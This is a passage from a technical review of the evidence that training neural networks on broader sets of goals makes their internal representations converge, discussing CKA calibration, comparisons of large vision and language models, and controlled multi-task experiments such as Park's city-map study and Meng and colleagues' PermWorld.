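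The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared. This is consistent with the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues themselves found between the tree score and the neighbour score. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, overlapped more than expected by chance in nearly all model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grew with model size.

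Shi and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' result for CKA. The threshold for a best-layer score tends to follow the layer with the highest effective dimension, even if the best match is at another layer. Calibration changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its sign after calibration in all four families they studied. The LLaMA-1 comparison had only three model sizes, so the reversal is weak evidence, but it is a good reason not to search for the best layer when the architecture makes the search unnecessary.

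### How breadth of goals could bias a score

More goals could raise chance CKA in the same way as more units. Suppose that models with one task have an effective dimension of 5 and models with ten tasks have an effective dimension of 50. Chance CKA between unrelated representations then rises from 0.05 to 0.51 with 100 inputs, but only from 0.001 to 0.01 with 5,000. Extra tasks can also lower chance CKA if they make a model concentrate its activity on a few map coordinates.

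In the toy model's structureless world, calibration usually reduces the alignment score to zero. With 100 entities and 900 goals per model, the expected score is 0.90 whether or not one model's entities are shuffled, because each entity is about equally unlike all the others. In the toy model, the claim that more goals raise alignment even without structure therefore holds only for the raw score. In the planar world, shuffling reduces the score to about 0.02, so nearly all of the alignment remains after calibration.

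Debiased CKA avoids the problem without shuffling. It leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects the remaining sums so that random re-pairing gives an average score of exactly zero. With 1,000 inputs, chance scores typically lie within a few thousandths of zero. In all four families that Shi and colleagues studied, calibration barely changed this score's trend.

### Other baselines

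A score above the shuffled baseline shows only that two models are related. Their similarity could still come from the inputs or the architecture, because shuffling also removes agreement from those sources.

To check how much of the similarity comes from training, a researcher can compare untrained copies of the same networks on the same inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on two different datasets had similar early layers and were much less similar to untrained networks, so training was responsible for much of the agreement. The gap between trained and untrained networks is not always so large, as Meng and colleagues' probes of permutations showed. The architecture must also stay the same when the number of goals changes. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), networks trained on the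 same task still clustered by architecture when compared with CKA.

Representations inherit some similarity from the raw inputs, so the inputs provide another baseline. For photographs, researchers can calculate a similarity table from the pixels, use regression to remove its contribution from each model's table, and compare what is left. Gröger and colleagues cite a method of this kind by Cui and colleagues (2022). This correction may remove too much, since similar pixels often reflect similar objects. If the inputs are arbitrary names that carry no information about the world, there is little to remove.

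Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling grouped inputs only within their groups, because ordinary shuffles can give misleading significance levels. For example, two models that represent only which country each city is in would score far above chance if a researcher shuffled all the cities together. Shuffling cities only within their countries tests whether the models' representations have anything more in common.

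### Which measures to use together

Debiased CKA and mutual nearest neighbours at several values of $k$, both calculated at a layer fixed in advance, are reasonable measures for comparing models with different numbers of goals. Stitching in both directions and linear probes for each known attribute would show whether the models share information that these scores miss. Each result needs baseline values from untrained networks and shuffled inputs, and the two similarity scores also need a comparison with the raw inputs.

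Disagreements between the measures are informative:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| CKA rises, but probes and stitching don't improve | Information that the models already shared became more prominent |
| Probes succeed on both models, but CKA is low | The models have the same attributes at different strengths or in different formats |
| CKA is high, but few nearest neighbours match | The models agree on the main divisions between inputs and differ on finer ones |
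| Many nearest neighbours match, but CKA is low | The models agree on small groups of inputs but not on the distances between groups |
| Stitching works only from A to B | A has the information that B's task requires, but B lacks some that A's task requires |
| Ordinary CKA rises, but debiased CKA doesn't | The effective dimension changed |

A probe tests more directly than CKA whether a model with narrow goals has a concept that people use, because the model may represent the concept only weakly and CKA could miss it. CKA is more relevant to whether the same attributes are equally prominent in two models.

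## What comparisons of large trained models can show

Most evidence for representational convergence comes from models that people trained for other purposes. Researchers download these models, show them the same inputs and compare their representations. They can choose which models to compare but not how the models differ, and models with more varied goals usually also differ in training data and size.

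### The 78 vision models

In 2024, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models to find out whether more competent models are more alike. They measured competence on 19 image-classification tasks from the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark. For each task, they trained a linear readout on each model's representations. They counted a model as solving a task if its accuracy was at least 80 per cent of the best accuracy among the 78.

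They then sorted the models into five groups by the share of tasks solved and calculated the average alignment within each group. They measured the alignment between two models by how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with its ten nearest neighbours in the other, using 1,000 photographs of places. Models in the groups that solved more tasks were more aligned with each other.

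The number of tasks a model solves measures the outcome of training, not the number of goals it was trained on. The readouts came after training and did not change the models, so the plot shows what each model turned out to be useful for.

Most of the models hardly differed in their objective. Sixty were ResNets, a type of convolutional network, trained with contrastive learning, usually with two altered copies of one picture as each matching pair. The 49 smaller ResNets were trained on 49 different datasets and the 11 larger ones on 11 datasets, many of them synthetic. One more ResNet was untrained. Only the remaining 17 models, all vision transformers, covered a range of objectives.

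Differences in competence among the 60 contrastive networks must therefore come mainly from their training images. Counting richer images as more tasks to defend the breadth explanation would only rename a property of the data, as with next-token prediction.

### Other explanations for the same plot

At least three other factors could make competence and alignment rise together.

| Difference between models | Possible effect on tasks solved | Possible effect on alignment |
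|---|---|---|
| Training images | Photographs prepare a model for more of the tasks than synthetic patterns do | Models that learn from photographs learn about similar things |
| Size and architecture | Large transformers tend to have more useful representations | The most competent group may consist largely of transformers |
| Kind of objective | Some objectives preserve more general information about an image | Models with the same objective may arrange images similarly |

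Each of these would produce an upward slope even if the number of goals had no effect on alignment. Comparing only the 49 small ResNets would remove the differences in size and architecture, but these networks also had the same kind of goal.

Grouping models by success could itself contribute to the slope. A model solves a task if a linear readout can recover the task's labels. Models in the top group solve at least 16 of the 19 tasks, so any two of them share at least 13 solved tasks. Models in the bottom group solve at most three, so two of them may share none. The grouping therefore guarantees that any two models in the top group share a good deal of information, whatever caused them to acquire it.

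Huh and colleagues found a similar trend between language and vision models. Language models that were better at predicting text were more aligned with vision models, and those more aligned with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. But the language models all had the same objective, next-token prediction, and differed in size and training text. Alignment with DINOv2 reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

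### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

One result from the same study looks more like an experiment on goals. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP models, which are vision models trained to match images with their captions, were more aligned with language models than other vision models were. Their alignment fell after they were fine-tuned, or trained further, to sort photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into about 12,000 categories.

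According to the breadth explanation, fine-tuning allowed the model to discard distinctions that language models make, because the classifier only needed to recognise categories, whereas CLIP needed to represent anything a caption might mention.

The loss of captions could also have caused the fall. CLIP learned from text as well as images, so some of its alignment with language models probably came from shared information about how people describe things. Fine-tuning replaced the captions with category labels, which contain much less of that information.

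A third possibility is that the goals became different without becoming narrower. Sorting images into 12,000 categories isn't obviously a narrow goal, but it gives a model little reason to represent what is happening in a picture. Huh and colleagues measured alignment on images from Wikipedia and their captions, which suit CLIP's original goal better than the sorting goal. Similarly, in the toy model, drawing two sets of goals from different families limits alignment, however many goals each set contains.

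Finally, any further training on new images might disturb what CLIP had learned. One could test this by continuing CLIP's original caption-matching training on the ImageNet photographs, with a caption for each. If alignment fell just as far, the change of goal would not be responsible. If it didn't fall, either the goal or the information in the captions could still be the explanation.

### Comparing objectives, data and architectures

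Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets to test whether similarities between models on one dataset carry over to another. For example, if model A is more like model B than model C on pictures of raccoons, is that also true on pictures of sunflowers?

The researchers calculated the CKA between every pair of models on each dataset. Then, for every pair of datasets, they correlated the model pairs' scores on one with their scores on the other. Similarity on one dataset predicted similarity on another most reliably among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, and less reliably among models trained on category labels or captions. Architecture and size did not appear to be major factors.

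This is good evidence that the kind of objective matters, but here it affects the consistency of alignment across datasets rather than its level. If three pairs of models scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on one dataset and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on another, the correlation would be perfect even though alignment was much higher on the second. The highest similarities were among models trained with captions, not among the self-supervised models.

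The models in this study had different goals, but their training data also differed. Models that learn from captions need captioned images, for example, and Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that objective, training data, architecture and size are often correlated across the models. There is also no obvious way to rank the three kinds of objective by breadth. Huh and colleagues would count both contrastive learning and filling in hidden parts of an image as training on many tasks.

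Some earlier stitching experiments also compared models with different goals. According to Huh and colleagues, *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (Lenc and Vedaldi, 2015) connected a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on photographs of places, and the combination still performed well. The networks were trained on different images and different labels, so compatible representations did not require the same images or the same labels. The early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones, as one would expect if goals mainly affect the later layers.

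Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that self-supervised models align closely with their supervised counterparts. Such a comparison can keep the images the same while changing the goal, but the labels give the supervised model extra information. It also changes the kind of goal rather than the number of goals, since neither objective includes the other.

Huh and colleagues cite evidence from Conwell and colleagues (2022) that training data also plays a large role in how well vision models align with the brain. They also cite a suggestion by Antonello and Huth (2024) that the generality of a model's representations explains this alignment better than the model's particular task does. This suggestion is closer to the breadth explanation, but generality, like the number of tasks solved, is a property of the finished model.

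### World models with different visual encoders

In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (August 2026), Li, Ma and colleagues varied one component of a model and kept the form of the objective the same. They trained systems to predict what happens next in five simulated environments. Two involve navigation, one involves pushing an object, and the others involve rope and granular material.

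Each system has two parts. A visual encoder, which the researchers took from an existing model and left unchanged, turns each frame into features. A six-layer transformer, the predictor, then uses recent features and actions to predict the features of the next frame. The encoders were four sizes of DINOv2, a ResNet and two other transformers: SigLIP, which learned by matching images with text, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden parts of images.

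Li and colleagues compared the predictors' nearest neighbours with those of a reference predictor that used the smallest DINOv2 encoder. Predictors with larger DINOv2 encoders were the most similar to it. Those with SigLIP and MAE became more similar to it over ten rounds of training in most environments, while the ResNet predictor remained the least similar. With longer training, the ranking stayed broadly the same, but similarity did not keep rising.

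After one round of training, the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders. Their similarity then often recovered by the tenth round, in several cases while the predictors became less like their own encoders. The predictors therefore did not simply inherit their similarity from the encoders, and learning to predict the same environment seems to have made some of the systems more alike.

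Competence doesn't fully explain the pattern. In one of the navigation environments, PointMaze, the system with the ResNet succeeded in 76 per cent of trials, slightly more than the three with larger DINOv2 encoders (72 to 74 per cent). Yet its predictor was the least similar to the reference. This lower similarity could be due to the ResNet's architecture, the information it preserves or the format of its features.

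Li and colleagues also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three layers of another, using small networks to connect them. The table shows how often the combined systems succeeded.

| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |

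In Wall, the other navigation environment, the original DINOv2 and SigLIP systems succeeded in 90 and 86 per cent of trials, so joining them noticeably reduced performance. Li and colleagues report a retention score, which is the combined system's success rate divided by the product of the two original rates. This score favours weak systems. If two systems each succeed half the time and their combination succeeds a quarter of the time, retention is 100 per cent.

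The study can't test breadth because the number of training goals never varies. Within each environment, every predictor predicts the next frame's features. The systems receive goals for planning only after training, so these goals can't have shaped the predictors. Testing breadth would require training some predictors to predict only one aspect of the next frame, such as the position of one object, and others to predict several.

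Even the shared objective differs slightly between systems, because each predictor has to produce its own encoder's features. Ziyin and Chuang's theory would therefore predict imperfect alignment. The results are compatible with this prediction, but the systems differed in too many ways for the results to confirm it.

### Images and text

Language and vision models differ in both their data and their goals, so alignment between them might suggest that convergence comes from the structure of a shared world. The strength of this argument depends on how much the models agree.

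*Back into Plato's Cave* tested this by searching for each item's nearest neighbours in larger collections. It compared DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA, using the same 1,024 images and captions as queries each time.

| Collection searched | Agreement on the nearest neighbour | Agreement on the ten nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 items | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| 15 million items | 0.1% | 0.8% |

As in Shi and colleagues' experiment, the models must agree on finer distinctions when the collection is larger. Given a picture of a car, both models might choose the only other car in a small collection. In a larger collection, the vision model might choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car.

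Agreement between two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew, so size alone doesn't explain the fall in agreement between vision and language models. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew to 1 per cent of the collection. The two kinds of model agree on broad categories but differ in how they arrange the items within them.

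Alignment had tended to increase with the strength of the language model, but this trend also levelled off among more recent models. Huh and colleagues had found that captions of up to 30 words gave better alignment than captions of five words, presumably because the longer captions left out less of the image. "Back into Plato's Cave" reports that neither richer captions nor stronger language models produced agreement on fine details.

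Comparisons of large trained models don't hold data fixed while goals vary, because everything about the models' training differs. A language model may ignore the angle of a car because its goals rarely depend on the angle or because captions rarely mention it. The models have been compared to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the perceptual world of a species. A tick and a bat differ in both their senses and what they need to do, so the analogy fits either explanation.

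### The human record

Another objection is that models may be converging on the human record of the world rather than the world itself. People decide what to photograph, what to write about and which categories to use as labels. Two models might therefore both separate dogs from wolves because people care about the difference, even if a learner without human data would divide animals differently. Huh and colleagues raise a related concern that designers often try to make AI systems reason like humans, which may push the systems towards human-like representations.

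The usual reply is that models trained on different modalities converge. DINOv2 learns from images without captions, and a language model learns from text without images, so neither can copy its categories directly from the other's data. If their categories still match, the reason may be that photographs and sentences both depend on the same objects.

Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, and used the counts to arrange the colours in three dimensions. They also arranged 20 colour words by how two language models represent them. Both methods gave roughly the same layout as a standard map of how people perceive colour. Nobody labelled the pixels, and the tendency for similar colours to occur next to each other presumably comes from light and surfaces rather than from human categories.

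However, people took the photographs with cameras designed for human eyes, and they use colour words to describe what they see. More generally, people produce both the images and the text, and they photograph the things they write about, so an interest in dogs could affect both.

Vision and language models agree mainly on broad categories, which weakens the reply. People name these distinctions most often, so the objection predicts agreement on them as well. A better test would compare models whose data didn't depend on human choices about what to record. The simulated environments in Li and colleagues' study come closer, but the encoders had already learned from images that people collected.

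If the objection is right, a system trained on human data might form familiar concepts even with unusual goals, while one that learned from its own sensors might not. The difference would be due to shared data rather than breadth of goals.

### What the comparisons rule out

Models can represent broad categories similarly even if they were trained with different objectives, on different images or even in different modalities, so alignment can't all come from training on identical material for identical purposes. But general competence is not currently enough to make representations match in detail. When a vision model and a language model are each useful for many tasks, the nearest neighbours of an item in a large collection still mostly differ between the two.

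The comparisons don't show whether breadth of goals increases alignment, because none of them varied the number of goals while holding the data and the learner fixed. Among the 78 vision models, competence varied with training images, size and objective. Fine-tuning changed CLIP's goal and removed its captions at the same time. Ciernik and colleagues compared different kinds of goal, and Li and colleagues kept the number of goals constant.

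## Controlled experiments that vary the number of tasks

Researchers who train their own models can train one on a single task and another on three while keeping most other things the same. So far they have done this only in small artificial worlds. Two of the studies below measured alignment between models. The others measured how extra tasks affect a single network, which is less direct evidence about convergence.

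### Seven tasks on one map

The most direct test is *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, by Core Francisco Park. Its world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities. Each city's name is a random number, so the name doesn't reveal the city's location. The models are never given coordinates. They learn to predict, one character at a time, lines of text that each contain a geometric question about some cities and its answer.

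| Task | Answer | Changes to the whole map that affect no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Shifting, rotating or reflecting it |
| Perimeter of a group of cities | Number | Shifting, rotating or reflecting it |
| Angle formed by three cities | 0 to 180 degrees | Shifting, rotating, reflecting or rescaling it |
| Compass direction from one city to another | One of eight | Shifting or rescaling it |
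| Area of the triangle between three cities | Number | Shifting, rotating or reflecting it, or stretching it one way and squeezing it equally the other way |
| Whether a city lies inside a group of others | True or false | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, rescaling or evenly stretching it |
| Whether two line segments cross | True or false | Shifting, rotating, reflecting, rescaling or evenly stretching it |

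The last column follows from the definitions of the tasks if one ignores rounding.

Park trained six-layer transformers on one, two or three of these tasks. He then used linear CKA to compare how two models represent the cities at the same layer. His averages cover only pairs of models with no task in common.

Apart from the crossing task, which no model learned alone, CKA at layer 5 was as low as 0.48 between models trained on different single tasks. When each model had two tasks, CKA was above 0.84 for every pair of models with different task combinations. Between models with no tasks in common, average CKA was about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6, whether each model had two tasks or three. In layer 3, the average was still rising at three tasks. The comparison cannot extend to four tasks per model, because two disjoint sets of four would require eight tasks.

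Chance can't explain scores this high. Each city's representation has 256 numbers, and the comparison covers about 4,500 cities, so CKA between unrelated representations could be at most about 0.06. The failure of the crossing task also provides an accidental control. Models trained only on crossing had the same architecture, city names and amount of training as the others, but their CKA with the others was close to zero, so sharing those things is not enough to make two models' representations similar.

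Extra tasks also made repeated runs more alike. Two models trained on the same single task from different initial weights could end up with noticeably different arrangements. With two tasks, repeated runs agreed at 0.89 or above. Models trained on pairs with no task in common were therefore almost as similar as two runs on the same pair. Huh and colleagues' argument predicts the greater similarity between repeated runs, since a model with more tasks has fewer acceptable representations.

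### More tasks also meant more distinct questions

Park attributes the rise to task diversity, "not just data quantity or performance pressure". The single-task models were accurate at their own tasks, so their low alignment was not due to poor performance. Nor was it due to unfinished training, since their representations stopped changing after roughly the first 15 per cent of training. Every model processed 42 million lines of text, regardless of how many tasks it had.

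The number of distinct lines did change, however, because each task came with a million lines of its own.

| Tasks | Distinct lines | Times the model saw each line | Lines processed per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 42 | 42 million |
| 2 | 2 million | 21 | 21 million |
| 3 | 3 million | 14 | 14 million |
| 7 | 7 million | 6 | 6 million |

A model with two tasks thus had twice as many distinct questions and trained on each one half as often. Heavy repetition might lead a model to memorise answers in an idiosyncratic way, so two models might look more alike simply because they memorised less.

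This probably isn't the whole explanation. If representations settle in the first 15 per cent of training, a single-task model has seen each line only about six times by then, compared with three for a two-task model. The single-task models also had enough information, since a million distance questions mention each city about 394 times on average, and three distances to known cities are normally enough to place a city on a plane. But more varied questions might still have led the representations to settle elsewhere. Training a single-task model on two million distinct lines would test this directly, but Park does not report doing so.

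### What the second task changed

When Park trained linear readouts to recover the cities' coordinates from single-task models, $R^2$ approached 1 for six of the seven tasks, all except crossing. Models trained on any one of those six tasks already encoded the cities' locations, so a second task can't have been the source of that information.

The format seems to have changed. *Multi-Task Pretraining Drives Representational Convergence*, which describes the same kind of experiment, reports that linear maps exist in all the models and that multi-task training amplifies them until they dominate the models' activity. As in the example with eight animals, CKA can rise because shared information becomes more prominent. By that example's formula, CKA rises from 0.48 to 0.85 if the variance along the shared direction grows by a factor of about 2.5 relative to the variance along the private ones.

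Breadth could still explain part of this, because adding tasks can tighten the requirements on a model's map. A model trained only on triangle areas can answer correctly from a stretched map, but one that must also give angles can't. Stretching lowers CKA but doesn't affect how well a linear probe recovers the coordinates, so a task that rules out stretching would raise CKA without changing the probe results.

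The distance task is a problem for this account. Distances determine the map except for shifts, rotations and reflections, none of which affect CKA. Distance therefore has at least as much separating power as any other task except compass, the only task that fixes which way is north. If tight requirements produced alignment, distance models should have been among the most similar to the others, but they were the least similar.

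A more plausible account is that having to do different calculations favours a common format. A network that only computes distances can store positions in whatever form makes distances easy to compute. If it must also compute directions or areas from those positions, plain coordinates are a reasonable compromise, and another network with two other geometric tasks may reach the same compromise. This would be a real effect of breadth, but it would depend on the tasks all being functions of the same two coordinates. Park leaves open why multi-task training makes the map easier to see.

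Crossing is the only task for which training on a companion task added content, because a model trained on crossing alone never learns a map. Breadth therefore affected capability as well as format. The crossing-only model can't do its one task, so it isn't a narrow expert, which complicates the comparison.

The experiment used the same map and goal family throughout, so it can't show whether breadth would have had the same effect in a world without a map to find. Park calls his support for the Platonic hypothesis partial because he tested only one architecture and one modality. He also says it is unclear whether the results generalise from small models to large natural settings.

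### Adding new cities to a finished map

The same study contains a warning about what high alignment implies. Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and trained it further on one kind of question about 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, mixing in some old questions to prevent forgetting.

After training on angle questions, the model could use the new cities fairly well in all the tasks, but after training on distance questions it could use them only for distances. When Park combined two kinds of question, the combinations that included distance did worse than the better of the two kinds alone. A readout trained on the old cities also located the new ones with nearly ten times the error when distance questions were included. A model that had learned about the new cities from the start placed them correctly, so their position in the ocean didn't cause the difficulty.

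The seven-task model had a clear map of the world, but it did not add what it learned from distance questions to that map. Two such models could therefore have very similar maps and still store new information in different places. Park notes that the link between low single-task CKA and poor integration is only a correlation, and distance is the only clear example.

### One to sixteen tasks on integers and permutations

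Meng and colleagues varied the number of tasks over a wider range, training small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks. Besides the permutation tasks, which they call PermWorld, they built IntWorld, whose tasks include adding two integers, finding their greatest common divisor and summing a number's digits. After this training, they trained linear readouts to predict properties that had not been among the model's tasks.

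The average $R^2$ of the readouts in PermWorld was:

| Training | $R^2$ on properties outside training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.215 |
| 1 task | 0.207 |
| 2 tasks | 0.259 |
| 4 tasks | 0.272 |
| 8 tasks | 0.308 |
| 16 tasks | 0.301 |

The score rose with the number of tasks up to eight, then levelled off. However, an untrained network achieved about two thirds of the highest score. In IntWorld, $R^2$ for transformers rose from 0.200 with one task to 0.371 with sixteen, but a simpler kind of network showed no such trend. The researchers conclude that task diversity can make a transformer's representations richer. Richer representations need not be more alike, so this result isn't yet evidence for or against convergence.

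Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with more tasks had less practice at each. A model with one task trained on 1.28 million examples of it, while a model with sixteen trained on about 80,000 examples of each. In IntWorld, this lowered accuracy at addition from 86 per cent with eight tasks to 35 per cent with sixteen. Huh and colleagues' argument is about representations good enough for every task, so it doesn't apply to a model that is bad at many of its tasks.

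Meng and colleagues' models hardly repeated any training data, and the broadest ones may have had too little training on each task. The experiment with cities raises the opposite concern, too much repetition. Park's models processed their lines many times over, and even the seven-task model processed six million of each kind.

### A related task can matter more than eight additional ones

One test in IntWorld separates the number of tasks from their content. Meng and colleagues gave trained models twenty examples of a new task, predecessor, which subtracts one from a number. The closest training task is successor, which adds one.

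| Training before the twenty examples | Accuracy on predecessor |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 4 tasks, without successor | 0.3% |
| 8 tasks, including successor | 72% |
| The same 8 without successor | 17% |
| 16 tasks, including successor | 21% |
| The same 16 with twice as many steps | 36% |

Removing one relevant task lowered the result by 55 percentage points, and adding eight further tasks lowered it by about as much. Doubling the sixteen-task model's training gave it as much practice per task as the eight-task model had, but it still did only half as well. Removing the successor task also gave the model slightly more practice on each remaining task, but this should have helped if it made any difference. The result varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation for the eight-task model was more than ten points), but not enough to explain a gap this large.

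The effect was limited to the predecessor task. With twenty examples, the eight-task model got less than 1 per cent of least common multiples right and couldn't sort lists at all, even though its training tasks included greatest common divisor, multiplication and comparison. In PermWorld, the benefit of earlier training depended heavily on the learning rate. Sixteen-task models beat untrained ones by about 12 percentage points at a low learning rate and by 3 at a higher one.

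### Relations between tasks and alignment between models

Meng and colleagues compared single-property models and found an average CKA of 0.1375 for the eight related pairs and 0.0903 for the other 112. When they shuffled the property labels, a difference this large occurred only 1.5 per cent of the time.

The test with transformed inputs, such as a permutation for one model and its inverse for the other, strengthens the case that the relation itself was responsible. The researchers also tried a transformation that was wrong for the pair. For all eight pairs, CKA was higher with the correct transformation than with the wrong one or none. If the transformation made no difference, the probability of such a consistent result would be 0.0078, the same as that of eight coin flips all landing the same way.

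Each of these models had one task ($K = 1$ in the toy model), so the number of tasks can't explain the differences. The differences came from how the two tasks relate to each other through the structure of permutations, which corresponds to the covariance between goals in the toy model.

The results for models with four tasks are harder to interpret. The researchers gave two models four properties each, with none in common, and varied how many of the first model's properties had a related property among the second model's.

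| Related pairs between the two models' tasks | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2935 |
| 1 | 0.2752 |
| 2 | 0.2662 |
| 4 | 0.3648 |

The score rose at every step in only one of twelve combinations of tasks and seeds. It should have risen steadily if relations produced alignment in a simple way. The average gain from zero to four related pairs was 0.07, with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the experiment couldn't have detected a modest effect.

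The first row also suggests that the number of tasks matters. Models with no direct relation scored 0.09 when they had one task each and 0.29 when they had four. These numbers come from separate experiments that Meng and colleagues don't compare, but the gap is much larger than the one between related and unrelated single tasks.

The gap might still depend on relations, because properties without a direct relation can have indirect ones. For example, the number at each position in a permutation is greater than the position's index (an excedance), less than it (a deficiency) or equal to it (a fixed point). The three counts therefore add up to the permutation's length, yet fixed points and excedances are not classed as a related pair. Such indirect links could occur in any of the sixteen cross-pairs between two sets of four properties, but two single properties form only one pair.

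Permutation length is another possible explanation. The permutations had between 2 and 30 numbers, and many of the properties tend to have larger values for longer permutations. Models that represent length prominently would look alike whatever else they had learned. The researchers corrected for length in their probes but don't describe a similar correction for CKA.

On balance, PermWorld and IntWorld suggest that relations between tasks matter more than the number of tasks. The transformed inputs and the predecessor test each isolate a relation, at least approximately, and each shows a clear effect. The evidence for number alone comes from comparing experiments in which indirect relations also became more common. The toy model implies that number matters too, since a shared structure shows up more reliably in a larger sample of goals.

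### Agents with more varied tasks

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of from correct answers. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) built a grid world called Banyan for experiments that vary the diversity of an agent's tasks. The agent moves around, picks up objects and combines or transforms them to make a target object. The rules for combining objects are the same in every task.

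The researchers separately varied the layout of the walls and objects, the identity of the objects in a recipe, and the shape of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which. They trained an agent on one collection of tasks, switched it to a new collection and compared its success just before and just after the switch. Increasing any of the three kinds of variety brought the drop in success closer to zero.

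In this report's terms, the layout is part of the world and the recipe is part of the goal. Varying the layouts and varying the objects in a recipe reduced the drop by similar amounts, so variety in the world helped about as much as that kind of variety in goals. Adding more recipe shapes also improved performance on the old tasks after the switch, which adding more layouts or objects did not visibly do. Seth and colleagues say this is because an agent can reuse the same order of steps in a new layout, while each new shape requires its own order.

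Over a sequence of ten collections, the agents trained on the most varied tasks stopped improving on new ones. With 16 layouts and 16 recipe shapes per collection, success at the end of a collection rose from about 0.69 in the first to 0.94 in the tenth. With 256 of each, it rose only from about 0.79 in the third to 0.81 in the tenth. But these agents' success on the first collection, which they were no longer practising, rose from 0.77 to 0.93. The same plateau appeared with larger networks, a transformer and several continual-learning methods, and in a separate world based on simulated physics.

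Seth and colleagues take this to mean that varied training teaches an agent more about what all its tasks share and less about what is specific to each. If so, agents trained on broad but different sets of tasks should be more alike than specialists. Nobody has checked this in Banyan, because the study measures transfer and does not compare agents' representations, which could differ greatly between two agents that transfer equally well. The study did find that an agent's initial predictions of future reward on new tasks had smaller errors if its earlier tasks had been more varied. This is compatible with better representations but does not show what those representations are.

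### Tasks that follow the hidden variables and tasks that don't

Theoretical neuroscientists have also studied networks with many tasks, to explain why some brain areas represent variables such as colour and shape in separate, reusable directions. One of their experiments is useful here because it varies the relation between tasks while keeping the world the same.

Johnston and Fusi started with five hidden variables and scrambled them into an input with an effective dimension of nearly 200. Their networks had to answer yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a random flat boundary the hidden variables fell on. To test whether a network had unscrambled the variables, they trained a linear readout on one half of the range of possible inputs and tested it on the other, where it can succeed only if the network represents the variables along the same directions in both halves.

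A network trained on one task collapsed all inputs onto a single line. With eight tasks, a readout trained to classify inputs in one half was more than 90 per cent accurate in the other. With nine tasks, a readout of the variables' actual values had an $R^2$ above 0.8. The networks developed this arrangement even though they could have solved the tasks from the scrambled input without it.

Adding tasks also gave the networks more answers for each training example, a problem similar to the one with distinct lines in the cities experiment. Johnston and Fusi tested a version in which each example came with the answer to only one task. The networks then needed 11 and 14 tasks to reach the same two levels, so the extra answers made some difference, but the effect of the number of tasks remained.

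The researchers then changed the kind of task. They divided each hidden variable into two or three ranges, which gave 32 or 243 compartments, and for each task they labeled every compartment "yes" or "no" at random. The hidden variables and inputs stayed the same, but the answers to one task gave almost no information about the answers to another. Networks trained on fifteen of these tasks did not recover the hidden variables, and they did worse with 243 compartments than with 32.

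The toy model gives an idea of what this would mean for alignment. Suppose two networks each have fifteen tasks, with none in common. Tasks with flat boundaries through the centre have an effective dimension of about 10, and random compartments have an effective dimension equal to the number of compartments.

| Tasks | $r$ | $K/(K+1+r)$ for $K=15$ |
|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries | 10 | 0.58 |
| 32 random compartments | 32 | 0.31 |
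| 243 random compartments | 243 | 0.06 |

The number of tasks and the hidden variables are the same in each row. If real networks behave like this, the number of goals has little effect on alignment until it is large enough for the goal family. Johnston and Fusi didn't compare networks with each other, so this remains a prediction.

They also mixed the two kinds of task. Networks with 15 flat-boundary tasks still separated the hidden variables fairly well when they also had more than 45 random tasks. The flat-boundary tasks all supported the same few directions, while each random task needed its own small addition. This suggests that a system with many peculiar goals could still form familiar concepts if it also had enough ordinary goals.

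### Noise and architecture as substitutes for tasks

Vafidis and colleagues tested their theorem on networks that receive a series of noisy observations. Most of these were recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each observation. As the theorem predicts, the networks represented the hidden variables well when they had at least as many tasks as variables, and poorly when they had fewer.

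More noise during training or a transformer architecture could partly replace additional tasks. Networks trained on three tasks with more noise recovered the hidden variables as well as networks trained on twelve with less noise. Transformers represented the variables in perpendicular directions as soon as they had as many tasks as variables, whereas recurrent networks needed many more tasks.

A difference that looks like an effect of breadth could come from the observations or the learner. If a researcher found that models with twelve tasks agree more than models with three, they would also have to check that the observations were equally noisy in both groups, since noisier observations might have produced the same agreement with only three tasks.

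Vafidis and colleagues argue that their theorem identifies the diversity and comprehensiveness of tasks as the key factor behind Platonic convergence, provided that individuals face similar everyday tasks that together span the underlying space of hidden variables. This condition relies on a shared world, because it assumes that all individuals have the same underlying space. The theorem also concerns tasks with flat or gently curved boundaries, which Johnston and Fusi's random tasks lack. The experiments by Vafidis and colleagues also examine one network at a time.

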